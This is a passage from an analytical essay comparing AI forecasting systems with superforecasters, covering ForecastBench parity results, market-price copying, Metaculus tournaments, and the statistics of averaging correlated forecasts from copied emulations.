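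In July, slightly earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. This matters because market questions more often concern one-off events, while dataset questions suit a machine that can look up many past values.

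Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap like the one observed could easily arise by chance. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems it was between 0.14 and 0.16, which makes a real human lead more plausible. The Institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

### Old forecasts and copied prices

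Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that all the human forecasts date from July 2024. The forecasters also did little updating and worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams.

The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. People's skill probably doesn't change much in two years, so the age of the forecasts is less of a problem than the lack of shared questions. The Institute must estimate how hard each set of questions was before comparing the scores, and it admits this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

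The human score is too high for judging a single emulation because it is the median of a group, as a reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Good Judgment says an average of about eight superforecasters answered each question. An emulation of one of them would probably start below the group's score.

Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters can see a market price. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 36%, and someone who copies it will usually do quite well. The Institute found that the predictions of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

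*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much of the scores on market questions could come from copying. The scores use ForecastBench's newer index, 100 × (1 − √Brier). Higher scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 50.

| Forecaster | Market-question score, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
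| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The Institute's basic models did hardly better than always forecasting 50% when they weren't given the price, and did worse than the price itself when they were.

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Two appeared to beat it, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that might have had no real advantage or disadvantage. After correcting for the number of entries, Dominus found that none demonstrably beat the market.

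This is a strict standard. Other people had singled out those two before Dominus ran the analysis, and each passes an ordinary statistical test on its own. The test also used the market price on the day forecasts were due, so entrants had to beat a slightly more accurate price than the one in their instructions, which was ten days older. On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 against the market's 0.100, which is decent evidence of a small advantage.

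A forecaster who is usually less accurate than the market may still know something that traders have missed. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tested for this by measuring how much better a statistical model predicts outcomes when it has a forecast as well as the market price. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts raised the probability the statistical model gave to the actual outcome by about 9% on average, for example from 60% to 65%, while adding the AI models' forecasts raised it by about 0.1%.

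If this is right, experienced people know something useful that the market doesn't, and an accurate emulation of such a person would know it too. But the human result comes from one round with 56 market questions. Vaticinus, which also builds forecasting systems, found a slightly larger effect for AI systems that do their own research, but it considers that result fragile.

### Results since August 2026

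In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition on the forecasting website Metaculus, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and that the competition lasted only four months. Luck also matters a lot in a single tournament.

Metaculus also runs a better-controlled comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answer the same questions during the same months. This avoids both the old human baseline and the adjustment for difficulty. The AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. The AI team was 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 it was 1.25 points behind on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead.

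In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, so a faithful copy of one of those four might have ranked first. But the professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

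The evidence for parity on questions that resolve within a few months is therefore good, and no longer depends on forecasts from 2024. Some AI systems have also made money by betting against markets. One developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, according to Hindustan Times. Copying market prices does not easily explain this gain, but speed may account for much of it, and newspapers are unlikely to report on people who lost similar bets.

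These results weaken the case for emulating a forecaster, because the AI systems have no life experience. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that language models lack the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience. But the forecaster now thinks this sense matters less than it seemed to. People often rely on it because proper research would take too long, and an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour.

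### What many copies would add

Averaging several people's forecasts usually improves accuracy because some of their errors cancel. Researchers could copy an emulation of the best forecaster a thousand times, but averaging their forecasts would help less because the copies would share most of their errors.

Suppose N forecasts each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ (rho). At ρ = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they are identical. The variance of the average adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, then divides by N²:

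[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but the first part stays the same. If ρ = 0.8 and N = 10, the variance is σ²(0.8 + 0.02) = 0.82σ². The average of ten forecasts has 18% less error variance than a single forecast, and its typical error is about 9% smaller. Identical copies that receive identical inputs, including any random noise, will make identical forecasts, so ρ = 1 and the variance is σ² however many copies there are.

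The table shows the share of a single forecast's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Correlation between errors | 2 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 do better than a thousand copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

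The psychologists Vul and Pashler measured something similar in people. They asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked without warning for a second, different guess. Mind Hacks' *Average guesses to hit the mark* (2008) reports that averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 6.5% when people made the second guess immediately and by 16% when they made it three weeks later.

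With two guesses, the formula becomes σ²(1 + ρ)/2. If the two guesses were about equally good, a 6.5% improvement implies a correlation of about 0.87, and a 16% improvement implies about 0.68. At a correlation of 0.87, averaging even an unlimited number of guesses would reduce the error variance by only 13%.

Other research found a larger but still limited benefit from repeated guessing. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* describes a task in which one person's repeated guesses could remove at most about half the error of the first guess. Asking just one more person removed about half the error, and asking ten people removed about 90%.

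It isn't clear which of Vul and Pashler's two results an emulation would come closer to. If researchers reset the emulation before every run, it wouldn't remember its earlier guess, which might make its guesses more independent. But every run would also start from the same state of mind and differ only because of noise, whereas a person asked again three weeks later has slept, read the news and thought about other things.

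Researchers could make the copies differ more by giving each one different documents to read. Much of the benefit would then come from the documents, and AI developers can do the same with their own models for far less money. xAI's entry to ForecastBench already averaged eight forecasts from one model. Running ten emulations for an hour would cost about $400,000 by the central estimate, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars for a forecast.

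Adding forecasters can make an average worse. In the summer tournament, the top ten AI systems scored almost as well as the professionals, but a team of all 274 systems scored 12 points below the professionals because most of the others were weaker. Copies of a superforecaster would at least avoid this problem, since they would all be equally good.

### New events and faster thinking

A frozen emulation would know nothing about events after its scan unless somebody told it again in every run. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) deals with the same problem in language models. A market price reflects new information until a question resolves, but a model without access to news has only what it learned in training. For a fairer comparison, the study also used the market price from the date each model's training data ended.

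Language models can partly make up for this by searching the web and keeping long documents available while they answer. A frozen emulation couldn't retain a long briefing, so it would be worse off than a language model whose training ended on the day of the scan.

Good update rules would solve that problem, but learning from experience doesn't help much when events move faster than they ever have. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In one example, a summer 2026 forecast gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so one miss proves little, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that the forecasters relied too heavily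 on the past.

An emulation might also run a few times faster than a person, which would help with questions that need a lot of reading. Faster research is one of the main reasons AI systems have caught up. But thinking faster can't reveal the result of a meeting that hasn't happened, or a secret nobody has written down. If the best possible forecast for an event is 50%, its expected Brier score is 0.25 however long the forecaster thinks.

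Nobody knows how close people already are to that kind of limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think trained people are near it on geopolitical questions such as elections. The same blog's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* is more optimistic about improvement. It roughly calculates that the best possible AI would give an average probability of between 54% and 62% to events that a good market puts at 50% and that do end up happening. An emulation of a current superforecaster would presumably improve on the market by less.

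### How to show that emulated experience helps

An emulation that matched its original's Brier score on equally hard questions would have preserved the original's skill. To test whether it was also useful, researchers could combine the market price with forecasts from the best AI systems and see whether adding the emulation's forecasts made the combination more accurate. The questions would have to be new, and all the forecasters would need access to the same news. Researchers should fix the method of combining forecasts before seeing any results.

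The emulation should also add more than a language model given the same person's interviews and past forecasts. Otherwise, the cheaper language model could have contributed as much as the scan.

Even a clear improvement might come from general intelligence rather than experience, so researchers would need to compare emulations of people with different histories. If experience helps, an emulation of a former diplomat who spent twenty years in Central Asia should improve forecasts about that region more than an equally able emulation of someone who has never been there, and its advantage should be smaller on questions about other places. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, which suggests that many emulations would fail this test, but the 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons suggest that some might pass.

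The test would also need many questions. With 99 questions, Metaculus could measure the gap between people and AI only to within about 3.6 points either way. Measuring a similar gap to within one point would take about 1,300 questions. If the emulation thought about each question for an hour, answering them all once would cost around $52 million.
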